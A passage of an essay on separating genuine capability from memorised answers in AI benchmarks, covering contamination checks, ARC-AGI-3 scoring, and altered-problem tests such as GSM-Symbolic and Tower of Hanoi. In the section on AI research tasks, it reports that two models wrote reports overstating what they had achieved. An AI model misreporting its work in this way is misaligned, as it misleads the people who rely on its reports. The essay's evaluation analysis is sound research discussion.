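If a model scores 60 percent on the new set and 68 percent on the old one, memorising a fifth of the old answers would explain the gap. A difference of up to about 3.6 points could easily be due to chance with sets this size and scores around 70 percent. The comparison also assumes that the two sets are equally hard, and it can't detect practice on the format, which helps equally with both.

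A more direct method is to see whether a model can recite the questions. Mingqi Wu and colleagues tried this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), after other researchers reported improving the mathematics scores of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models by reinforcement learning with random rewards. The improvement was surprising because random rewards contain no information about which answers are right.

Wu and colleagues gave one of these models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, only the first 60 percent of each problem in a benchmark called MATH-500. It completed 54.6 percent of the problems word for word and answered 53.6 percent correctly. The figures for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. When the researchers repeated the test with a benchmark released after the Qwen model, Qwen completed none of the problems exactly. They then trained the model on randomly generated arithmetic problems, which could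 not have been in its earlier training data. Its performance improved with correct rewards but not with random ones.

These results are hard to explain without recall, since a problem with its last two-fifths missing usually can't be solved. The model may still have been able to solve the problems it had memorised. *Reason to Rote* showed, in experiments with small addition models, that a system can have both the stored answer and a working method. But the results do show that nobody could tell from the model's MATH-500 score which of the two it was using.

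### Software benchmarks and remembered repairs

The same thing has happened to much harder tests. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from real software projects. The model reads a description of a fault and the program as it stood before the repair, and has to fix the fault. Hidden tests then check the result. The projects are public, so anyone can train a model on the repaired versions.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. To look for contamination, OpenAI had used its model GPT-5 to question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to fifteen turns about each task. Each of the three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task given only the task's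 identification number. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

GPT-5 could see the answers while it questioned the models, so it might have revealed some of them. OpenAI used another model to check for this. But OpenAI published only examples, not the number of tasks each model remembered, so nobody can subtract the effect of remembering from a model's score.

The difference between remembering an answer and knowing a subject is not always clear. For example, the hidden tests for one task in Django, a widely used web framework, require a new setting called "edit_only", which the task description does not ask for. GPT-5.2's written working included the detail that this setting had appeared in about version 4.1, which the model had evidently learned from documentation or code. A good engineer who works with Django every day might know this too, but someone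 with only the task description would have been unlikely to choose that name.

OpenAI also found that many tasks were faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that its earlier model o3 had often failed, and judged that 82 of them (59.4 percent) had serious defects, such as tests that reject correct repairs. Those 82 tasks make up about 16 percent of the benchmark. A model that had not seen them before would be very unlikely to score much above 84 percent, and the best published score was already 80.9 percent. Higher scores near this level may therefore reflect memory of the tasks rather than greater skill.

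OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. But OpenAI's automated review, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of the tasks broken, and human engineers found 249. By the lower count, 531 tasks were sound, so a model that passed 80.3 percent, or 587 tasks, must have passed at least 56 broken ones. About 30 of the broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete repair would pass. For the other broken tasks it passed, the model must have guessed what the tests required, inferred it from the surrounding code or remembered it.

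Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, cite a review of 55 studies which concluded that no method of detecting contamination works reliably for all kinds of contamination and all kinds of access to a model. They infer that testers can rarely rule contamination out, which weakens any inference from a score to a capability. This is right for published benchmarks. They also claim that language models do well on benchmarks because the training data contain much of the test. That doesn't follow from the difficulty of ruling contamination out, and GSM1k is evidence against it. Finally, they point to the low initial scores on SWE-Bench Pro, while admitting that its tasks were longer and harder. The later rise to 80.3 percent makes those scores poor evidence of a lasting inability, though the public tasks could have leaked during those eight months. To distinguish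 capability from contamination, testers need problems that are not on the web at all.

### ARC-AGI-3

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus of 2019, now called ARC-AGI-1, to be new in this sense. In each puzzle, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to another grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so a remembered answer doesn't help, and the official scores come from puzzles that developers never see.

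Even so, the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, believes that practice has weakened this protection. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's report on the third version of the test, explains how. A model can write new puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the solutions by program and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these, few private puzzles will differ much from one it has practised. The report gives a small piece of evidence from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received a puzzle as numbers but referred in its reasoning to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". Those are the colours the benchmark uses, but nobody had told the model about colours, or that the puzzle came from ARC. This shows that the model was familiar with the format, but doesn't show that it recalled the private puzzles.

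ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in full in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and has a few possible actions, but gets no instructions and is not told what counts as winning. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols. They considered two games probably too alike if one program could play both and was less than half as long as two separate programs combined. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered it for the test only if at least two of them completed every level.

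There are 25 public games and 110 private ones, and the private games have deliberately different mechanics. Half the private games are used to test companies' models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks. The foundation guards the other half more closely and uses them for its competition.

Scores depend on how many actions a player needs. If a good human player completes a level in $h$ actions and the model takes $a$, the model's score for the level is

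$$\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

and later levels count for more. A model that takes ten times as many actions as the person scores only 1 percent, so a low score might mean slowness and not failure. But the testers stop a model after about five times the human number. A model that completed every level just within that limit would still score about 4 percent. The leading models of March 2026 scored between 0.1 and 0.5 percent, so they were failing most levels outright.

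The foundation also showed how easily someone who knew the games could make a model look better. Researchers at Duke University studied three of the public games, then wrote software to guide Anthropic's Opus 4.6. With this software, the model's score rose from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of one game but stayed at 0 on another game. Most of the ability to play the first game was in the software the researchers had written.

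Scores without such coaching then rose very quickly.

| Model, 2026 | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the company's own software |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | 38.3%, run by OpenAI |
| Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The last row comes from ARC Prize figures quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. ARC Prize's *Results* confirms the 100 percent figure and lists models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic above 97 percent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels.

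The two columns differ in what the model keeps from one move to the next. In the standard setup, it loses its reasoning after each action, except for the notes it writes. The adapted setup keeps that reasoning and condenses older material when the record gets long. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 percent in the adapted setup with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than in the standard setup at maximum effort.

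OpenAI argued in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that commercial developers normally fit their software to a model's features, whereas the standard setup is deliberately generic. Chollet accepted part of this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out software that contains knowledge of the benchmark, but allows general settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for the test. That distinction seems sensible. A person who forgot most of their reasoning after every move would also play badly, but we would not conclude that they could not work out the rules of a game. The adapted score is therefore the better guide to whether a model can work out the rules, though the standard score better indicates how it will do in software that discards its reasoning.

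It is harder to tell whether the games were still new in Chollet's second sense by the time the scores rose. The foundation had released a preview with playable games in July 2025, so by the summer of 2026 any developer could have trained a model on thousands of similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3 and its format were public, though this does not show that the company trained on the test's own games. ARC Prize attributed the model's success to better logical reasoning.

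Witness is a private set of puzzle games belonging to the researcher Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, but in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Practice on similar games would produce this pattern. However, the evidence comes from one small benchmark and one model, and later models have done far better on ARC-AGI-3.

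The competition provides some independent evidence, because its entries run offline on the closely guarded games. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning team, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56 percent. Leaked games are unlikely to explain that score, but the entrants built their systems for this test, so the result is not evidence about other kinds of tasks.

Marcus, who had doubted that high benchmark scores showed flexibility, called the September result impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and said the key question was how robust the ability is. The scores show that the best models can work out the rules of private games they have not played, a real capacity that no frontier model had in March. They don't show how robust that capacity is, because they don't measure how far a game can depart from the ARC-AGI-3 style before the models can no longer work out its rules.

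### Unsolved problems and unpublished results

Unsolved problems meet Ryle's condition better than any private test, because an answer that does not yet exist cannot be leaked. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch reported that month that they contain solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, and that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after posting them because of a sign error. About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's November article "...and the proof is checked in Lean".

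Checking a proof can establish that it is correct, but not that it is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that the model had found solutions in published papers. On that site, "open" meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. Some of the 372 problems might also have forgotten solutions, but it is very unlikely that all of them do, and one new proof is enough to refute the claim that a model only recalls.

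Judging how broad the model's capacity is requires more evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz's "New Math from OpenAI" (October 2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. Its success rate was about 9 percent, if progress on a problem counts as success. That figure depends on the list of problems. Open problems range from questions that a few specialists have briefly considered to ones that nobody has solved in a century of trying, and there is no natural way to draw a random sample of them. A tester therefore cannot use this number in the sampling formula to obtain a bound for mathematics in general. The 91 percent failure rate also does not show that the capacity is slight, since a mathematician who solved 9 percent of the open problems they tried from any reasonably hard list would be famous.

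The list of attempts is still valuable. If OpenAI had published only the successes, readers could not have told whether the model solves one such problem in ten or one in ten thousand.

Testers can also use finished research that the model does not know about, which gives them a human result to compare with the model's. In "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?" (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a way of training AI systems, and compared their inventions with a method that human researchers had recently found. Two of the models did not know of the human method. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of that method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both wrote reports that overstated what they had done. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better, but they did not fully solve the task either.

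The models that had seen the method in training were also newer, and probably better at research anyway, so the study can't show how much of the difference in scores came from having seen the answer. To separate the two effects, Epoch AI would need a method that none of the four models had seen, or two versions of one model that differed only in whether their training data included the method. The low scores of the first pair do show that what those models had learned from training data about AI research was not enough to rediscover this result.

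*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a related test, which Peter Kirgis, Andrew Schwartz, Stephan Rabanser and others carried out with the researchers who had written two unpublished papers. These researchers wrote down their main research questions, and AI agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer them. The researchers rejected both resulting papers. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed them, but dropped these because of poor data and left more than half of the budget for running the models unspent. The test covered only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. But the agents could not have succeeded by remembering a published answer, so a pass would have been convincing, and their failure therefore deserves some weight.

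### Training records and sealed tests

If a developer gives testers access to the training data, they can search it for the test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) did this on a small scale, comparing 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 questions from twelve groups of benchmarks, or nearly five million pairs. It searched for identical passages, then for near-duplicates, and then for tasks that meant the same thing in different words. The check covers only those training tasks. If the project started from a model that someone else had already trained, that model's earlier training data could still contain the questions. For a leading model, testers would have to search trillions of tokens.

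A complete search can find copies and paraphrases, but testers would still have to judge how similar a practice problem can be before the test problem stops being new. A developer could measure how much the similarity matters by training two copies of a model, one without the test questions or anything derived from them, and comparing their scores. This takes little compute with small models. With the largest, it would take as much as a second training run, so developers are more likely to do it for a late stage of training than for all of it. Where nobody can inspect or repeat the training, a tester can still alter a known problem so that a remembered answer becomes wrong.

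The other remedy is to keep the test sealed. OpenAI recommends putting benchmarks behind passwords and marking them with canary strings, unusual sequences of characters that let developers recognise the files and leave them out of training. Both depend on the developer's cooperation. A stricter procedure would have someone with no stake in the result write the questions after training had finished, use them once, and run the model on a computer that its developer cannot read. A test described as private may not meet this standard. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of mostly unpublished research-level problems. Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, has disclosed that OpenAI paid for it and has had access to a large share of its problems.

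Keeping a test secret also prevents outsiders from checking whether its questions are sound. Engineers found the broken tasks in the two software benchmarks because they could read the questions and the hidden tests. Testers could address this problem by publishing the questions and every model's answers after each use, then writing new questions for the next model.

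## Whether success carries over when the problems are changed

A tester who cannot find out what a system has practised can still change the problems. Ryle asked for tests that were "judiciously variegated". Different kinds of variation give evidence against different explanations of a right answer.

| Change | Example, starting from 7,488 ÷ 24 | What success counts against |
|---|---|---|
| New numbers | 9,576 ÷ 24 | Recall of a stored answer |
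| Irrelevant addition | 7,488 apples go into 24 crates, five of them painted green | A habit of doing something with every number in the question |
| Longer input | A twenty-digit number divided by a ten-digit one | A complete table of answers, or a method that works only on short numbers |
| Changed rule | The same division in base 9 | Steps that work only under the usual conditions |
| Different task, same concept | How many crates of 24 are needed for 7,500 apples? | A routine for one type of question |

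Failure after a change is harder to interpret than success, because the change may have made the problem harder even for someone who has the capacity. Most adults could divide 7,488 by 24 on paper, but few could do it in base 9 without practice. An experiment with altered problems therefore needs to distinguish a missing capacity from an added difficulty, and several of the best-known such experiments do this poorly.

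### New names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, into templates. A program then filled in new names and numbers to make 50 versions of each. The researchers also wrote harder versions with extra conditions, and versions with a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. They tested 25 models, four of which appear below.

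| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing the names in the problems made less difference than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were reproducing steps from similar problems in their training data rather than reasoning.

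The results for new names and numbers only weakly support this. A score of 87 percent on 100 problems has a margin of error of about 7 points, so much of an 8-point fall could be due to chance. Some of the published scores also look like copying errors. Gemma-7b and its fine-tuned version scored 50 and 33 percent on the original problems, but both are listed at exactly 25.6 percent on the new versions.

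Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models, using a statistical method that accounts for differences in difficulty between problems. Only eight models showed a significant change. The new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, and when the researchers accounted for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight.

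Eight is still many more than the one model in twenty expected by chance, so the new versions probably were harder for some of these models. But the reasons seem to differ. Phi-2's decline disappeared when it wrote a program and left the arithmetic to a computer. Gemma-2b's disappeared when it listed the known quantities before solving the problem. For two others, the researchers found no explanation except reliance on learned patterns. All the models were small and are now old. In the original study, GPT-4o's score hardly declined, and o1-preview's fell by only about 3 points, which could easily be chance.

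Marianna Nezhurina and colleagues found much larger effects with one short problem in *Alice in Wonderland* (2024). Alice has *N* brothers and *M* sisters, and the model has to say how many sisters Alice's brother has. The answer is *M* + 1, because Alice is his sister too. Success rates varied sharply with *N* and *M*, although the reasoning is the same for any small numbers.

The researchers used easier questions about the same family as controls. One asks how many brothers Alice's sister has, which is *N*, and another asks for the total number of girls, which is *M* + 1. Models did well on these, so they could evidently read the numbers, follow the family relations and add one. Early reasoning models, such as o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, did much better on the original problem, but their scores still varied widely on slightly more complicated versions. These results are better evidence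 of a fault than the small declines on *GSM-Symbolic*, because the controls rule out the obvious added difficulties as explanations. They also show that testing one version of a problem can mislead, since a tester who happened to choose favourable numbers would have seen nothing wrong.

### Irrelevant clauses and unlikely answers

The largest declines on *GSM-Symbolic* came from adding irrelevant clauses to the problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

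Other problems in the set were less clear. One asked how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and the models left the donated items out of the comparison. People usually mention things because they matter, so a careful student might do the same. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not give the problems to people, but children do make mistakes of this kind. In a French study from around 1980, researchers told pupils that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. Most combined the numbers and gave an age.

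A pupil who does this can still add but lacks the judgement to decide when adding is appropriate. A tester who wants to assess that judgement should include such problems. The decline in performance when irrelevant clauses are added therefore counts against a general ability to solve word problems, but not against the ability to do the arithmetic in them.

An answer can also be hard for a language model to produce because it is unlikely text. R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues tested this in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) with a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding takes the same steps whatever the sentence says, but GPT-4 correctly decoded 51 percent of likely sentences and only 13 percent of unlikely ones. In a 2024 follow-up, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did much better, but its accuracy still ranged from 92 percent for the most likely sentences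 to 47 percent for the least likely.

A good test of whether someone is following a rule should include problems whose correct answers look wrong. A person decoding a message may guess the end of a familiar sentence, but someone who decodes letter by letter will also get an unlikely sentence right. In long division, a teacher can set problems with answers such as 100,001.

### Changed rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of 11 tasks that language models did well. For example, they changed addition from base 10 to base 9, where a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. There, 46 + 37 makes 84, because 6 + 7 is one nine with 4 left over. The table shows some of GPT-4's results when they asked it to think step by step.

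| Task | What changed | Score under the usual rule | Score under the changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Predicting a program's output | Positions in a list start at 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
| Judging whether chess openings are legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% |
| Drawing conclusions from premises | The premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% |

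Half the chess openings were legal, so 53.6 percent is hardly better than guessing.

Wu and colleagues also checked whether the models had understood the changed rules. When asked for the next number after a given one in base 9, GPT-4 was right 90 percent of the time, and it always gave the correct starting squares for the knights and bishops. GPT-4 therefore usually identified the new rule correctly but could not apply it throughout a longer task.

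Familiarity seems to explain much of the difference. GPT-4 scored 74 percent in base 16, which programmers often use, but only 56.5 percent in base 11, even though base 11 is closer to ordinary arithmetic. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, its score in base 9 rose sharply to 88.4 percent. The examples may have taught GPT-4 something, or brought out an ability that the plain question did not.

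The researchers did not test people, but they suggest that people could adapt to such changes given enough time. This is plausible for arithmetic in base 9, but less plausible for judging chess openings with the pieces rearranged.

Whether the failures count against a capacity depends on which capacity the tester has in mind. A boy who has never heard of base 9 may fail every problem in it and still be able to do long division, because nobody counts base 9 as part of long division. His failure would count against a broader capacity, such as understanding how place value works in any base. Similarly, GPT-4 could add two-digit decimal numbers, but its method did not reliably extend to other bases. Wu and colleagues accept that reciting and reasoning can coexist, since most scores under the changed rules were above chance.

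GPT-4 is also more than three years old. The best models of late 2026 can work out the unstated rules of private games in ARC-AGI-3, and doing so requires more than following a rule written in the prompt.

### Multiplication and length

A failure on longer problems may reflect how a network was trained rather than what it could learn. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing any steps. After ordinary training on 80,800 examples, a network got only about 1 percent of new products right, and one with six times as many layers did no better.

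To see why this is difficult, number the digits of each factor and of the product from the right, starting at 0. If the factors have digits $a_i$ and $b_j$, the product's digit in position $k$ is

$$c_k = (s_k + r_{k-1}) \bmod 10, \qquad s_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j$$

where $r_{k-1}$ is the carry from the position to its right, and "mod 10" means keeping only the last digit. The last digit of the product depends on one pair of digits. A digit in the middle depends on as many as four pairs, plus a carry that depends on all the pairs further right.

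The network learned the product's first digit and last two digits early, and the third digit from the right later. It never learned the other four, but it still got about 81 percent of individual digits right. This network could score nearly full marks on a multiple-choice test where the wrong options had the wrong last digits, without being able to multiply.

Bai and colleagues found two ways to fix the problem. In one, they started with training examples that included written working and removed a little more of it in each round until none was left. This network got every test problem right. In the other, they trained the network to predict the running total at each position as well as the answer, which raised its accuracy to 99 percent. There are 81 million problems that multiply two four-digit numbers, and the training examples covered only about one in a thousand of them, so these networks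 cannot have recalled most of the answers.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the difficulty of multiplication comes from writing numbers in a single row. If the digit products are laid out in a grid, each step depends only on its neighbours, and a network with 321 parameters can multiply. This fits Barman and colleagues' finding that help with lining up columns greatly improved addition of long numbers.

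Neither of the repaired networks has shown an open-ended capacity, however, because Bai and colleagues tested them only on four-digit numbers.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025 another group at Apple, including some of the researchers behind *GSM-Symbolic*, reported that models trained to reason at length fail completely on puzzles beyond a certain size. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules:

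- Tower of Hanoi: the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- Checker Jumping: red and blue checkers on a line have to swap sides by sliding or jumping forwards.
- River Crossing: actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
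- Blocks World: the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern by moving only the top ones.

The models had to list every move, and a program checked the list. One illegal move made the whole solution wrong. Most of the tests used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, with 25 attempts at each size.

On easy puzzles, models without extended reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better. On harder ones, the reasoning models did better, but beyond some size all of them scored close to zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. On Tower of Hanoi, models began to fail badly at seven or eight disks. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of room to write more. Shojaee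 and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

The best-known reply was *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which Alex Lawsen wrote with help from Anthropic's model Claude Opus. It objected that the longest Tower of Hanoi solutions could not fit in the permitted output. It also pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, and that the models had scored zero for failing to solve these cases.

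Both objections were correct about the largest puzzles. A 15-disk solution has 32,767 moves, which would exceed the limit of 64,000 tokens even if each move took only two tokens. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with more than five pairs. But the failures began with much smaller puzzles. With eight disks, the first illegal move usually came after about 40 or 50 of the 255 moves, long before the model reached the token limit. In River Crossing with three pairs, it came at about the fourth move.

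Lawsen's comment also reported a preliminary test in which models, instead of listing the moves, had to write a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle. They did this very accurately in fewer than 5,000 tokens. They could therefore state the method, but they may have recalled it, since the standard program appears in many textbooks. A stronger test would change the rules so that the textbook program no longer works.

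Shojaee and colleagues replied that a model's use of a tool shows nothing about its own reasoning, just as a student's use of a calculator shows nothing about the student's. But a student who writes a correct program for long division, unlike one who is given a calculator, has shown an understanding of the method, though not the ability to carry it out by hand for hundreds of steps. The two sides were partly arguing about different capacities.

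Shojaee and colleagues also found that models did no better when the prompt included a method for solving the puzzle, and took this to mean that the models could not carry out prescribed steps. But the models probably already knew the method for Tower of Hanoi, so including it added little. For Checker Jumping, the method was a search that tries legal moves and backs up when stuck. Carrying out this search by hand can take many more steps than the solution itself, so it is not surprising that the method did not help.

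Later tests gave mixed results. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) asked for the Tower of Hanoi moves in smaller batches, so that the length of the answer mattered less, and models still had difficulty at around eight disks. On River Crossing puzzles that had solutions, they succeeded with more than 100 pairs. Puzzles of that size need a boat that holds at least four, and can then be solved by repeating one pattern of crossings, so this success does not explain the earlier failures with three pairs and a two-seat boat. Those failures remain the hardest result in the original study to explain, because the puzzle is short and is the old riddle of the three jealous husbands with actors and agents in place of the couples.

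In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues reported in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that they had solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system asked a language model for one move at a time, gave it the current position and the strategy, and accepted a move only when enough of the model's answers agreed. The model could therefore apply the rule to a single move very reliably. But the whole system solved the puzzle, not the model alone, because the designers had supplied the strategy and the method of catching errors.

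### How much decline is compatible with having a capacity

People also make more mistakes on longer problems. If each step is independent and has a chance $q$ of being right, the chance of getting $n$ steps right in a row is $q^n$, as with a run of separate problems. The table applies this formula to Tower of Hanoi.

| Disks | Moves | 99% accurate per move | 99.9% accurate | 99.99% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
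| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |

Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves needed. A player who makes one mistake in a hundred moves will therefore usually solve the five-disk puzzle but almost never the ten-disk one, even though they are equally good at choosing each move in both. So a sudden fall to zero is not enough to show that a method has broken down.

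The tester can check whether a constant rate of mistakes fits the results, and in the Apple experiment it does not fit well. If the first mistake in the eight-disk puzzle typically comes around move 50, a player with a constant rate makes about one mistake in 50 moves and should solve the five-disk puzzle only about half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. Its rate of mistakes must have been higher in the larger puzzle, perhaps because it had more disks to keep track of. Randomness in the choice of words does not explain the failures either. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18 percent of eight-disk puzzles with the usual randomness, and almost none when Shojaee and colleagues removed it.

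By the same calculation, occasional slips cannot explain the drop in addition accuracy that Barman and colleagues reported. At its error rate on familiar lengths, Lucie-7B should still have got about 97 percent of sums right when the numbers had one or two more digits, but it got 13.6 percent right.

A system can therefore have a capacity even though its score falls, if its rate of mistakes per step stays roughly constant or rises for a reason the tester can remove. There may be such a reason for the eight-disk failures, since people normally solve Tower of Hanoi while looking at the disks, while the models had to keep track of the position internally or write it out. If the mistakes continue when the system is shown the current position, or all occur on one type of problem, the tester has better grounds to conclude that it lacks the method.

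How much a decline matters in practice is a separate question from whether the system has the capacity. An accountant who gets one long sum in ten wrong can add, but someone should check their accounts.

### Different tasks that use the same concept

A system can be nearly perfect at a task and still lack the understanding that the task seems to require. Keyon Vafa and colleagues showed this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), where they trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The models almost always produced valid routes between a given starting point and destination, which suggested that they had learned the street map.

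Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the models' answers were consistent with any single map. Two routes that end at the same corner should allow the same onward journeys, while routes that end at different corners should differ in at least one. This is the idea behind Moore's machines, in which what happens next depends only on the current state. The models often failed both parts of the test. The researchers also reconstructed the map that best fitted the models' routes, and it contained streets that do not exist, some of which passed over other streets.

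Because of these mistakes, one model's success rate fell from nearly 100 to 67 percent when the researchers forced detours at just 1 percent of turns. Models trained on random journeys instead of efficient ones learned a much more accurate map, presumably because random journeys include places that efficient routes avoid.

People's mental maps are inaccurate too, but drivers can look at street signs, while the models had only their own record of the turns. The models could give directions on ordinary journeys, where most users would have no complaint. But they lacked the capacity to find a way when something unexpected happens, and the experiment shows that testing them on more ordinary journeys would not have revealed this, however many were used.

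*The Path Not Taken* (2026) applied the same idea to computer programs. It asked models to predict what a program would do with a given input, and to change the input so that the program would take a different path. Someone who understands the program should usually be able to do both, but many models succeeded at only one. In some cases a model found an input that changed the program's path but could not reliably predict what the program would do.

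If one of two tasks needs an extra step, a lower score on it is weaker evidence that a system lacks the ability both tasks require. In *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), reasoning models such as o4-mini almost perfectly predicted what a program would output if one of its inputs changed. They got less than half right when they also had to infer a hidden fact from what the program had actually done. The second task includes the first, so lower scores on it are expected. The drop suggests that the models had trouble inferring the hidden fact, and does not cast doubt on their ability to follow the program.

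### Whether success on one test predicts success on others

Nobody can try every variation, so it would be useful to know when success on one test makes success on another likely. Psychologists have studied this in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman found that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. He attributed the pattern to a single underlying factor, which he called general intelligence.

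David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests and found that models with high scores on one test tended to have high scores on the rest. A single general factor accounted for much of this tendency. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues had found that three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, fitted the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks better than one factor did. The number of factors depends partly on which models and tests the researchers include. Many open models are also adapted from the same few originals, so 591 models provide much less evidence than 591 unrelated ones would.

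Such a factor describes differences between models and doesn't show how general each model is. Suppose that three companies each build a lookup table covering division, chemistry and law. The smallest table holds 20 percent of the answers in each subject, the next holds 50 percent and the largest 80 percent. Scores in the three subjects would correlate perfectly, and one factor, the size of the table, would explain all the differences between the systems, even though each system can only look up answers.

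Systems can also share a general method without their scores correlating across subjects. Three systems might all have an excellent general method for every subject and differ only in occasional random slips. Their scores would hardly correlate, because there would be no lasting differences between the systems for a factor to explain.

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that people's test scores can correlate in the way Spearman found even if there is no general ability, as long as each test draws on many small, independent skills and the tests share some of them. A company that spends more on data and computation for a language model will usually improve many skills at once, which would produce a common factor whether or not the skills depend on each other.

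The common factor is still useful for prediction, because a new model that does well on several tests will probably do well on others of the kind included in the analysis. Wu and colleagues also found that models with higher scores under the usual rules tended to have higher scores under changed ones. But GPT-4, the best of their models at base-9 addition, got most of the sums wrong. A tester can therefore use a correlation to rank models correctly without learning whether any of them can do the task.

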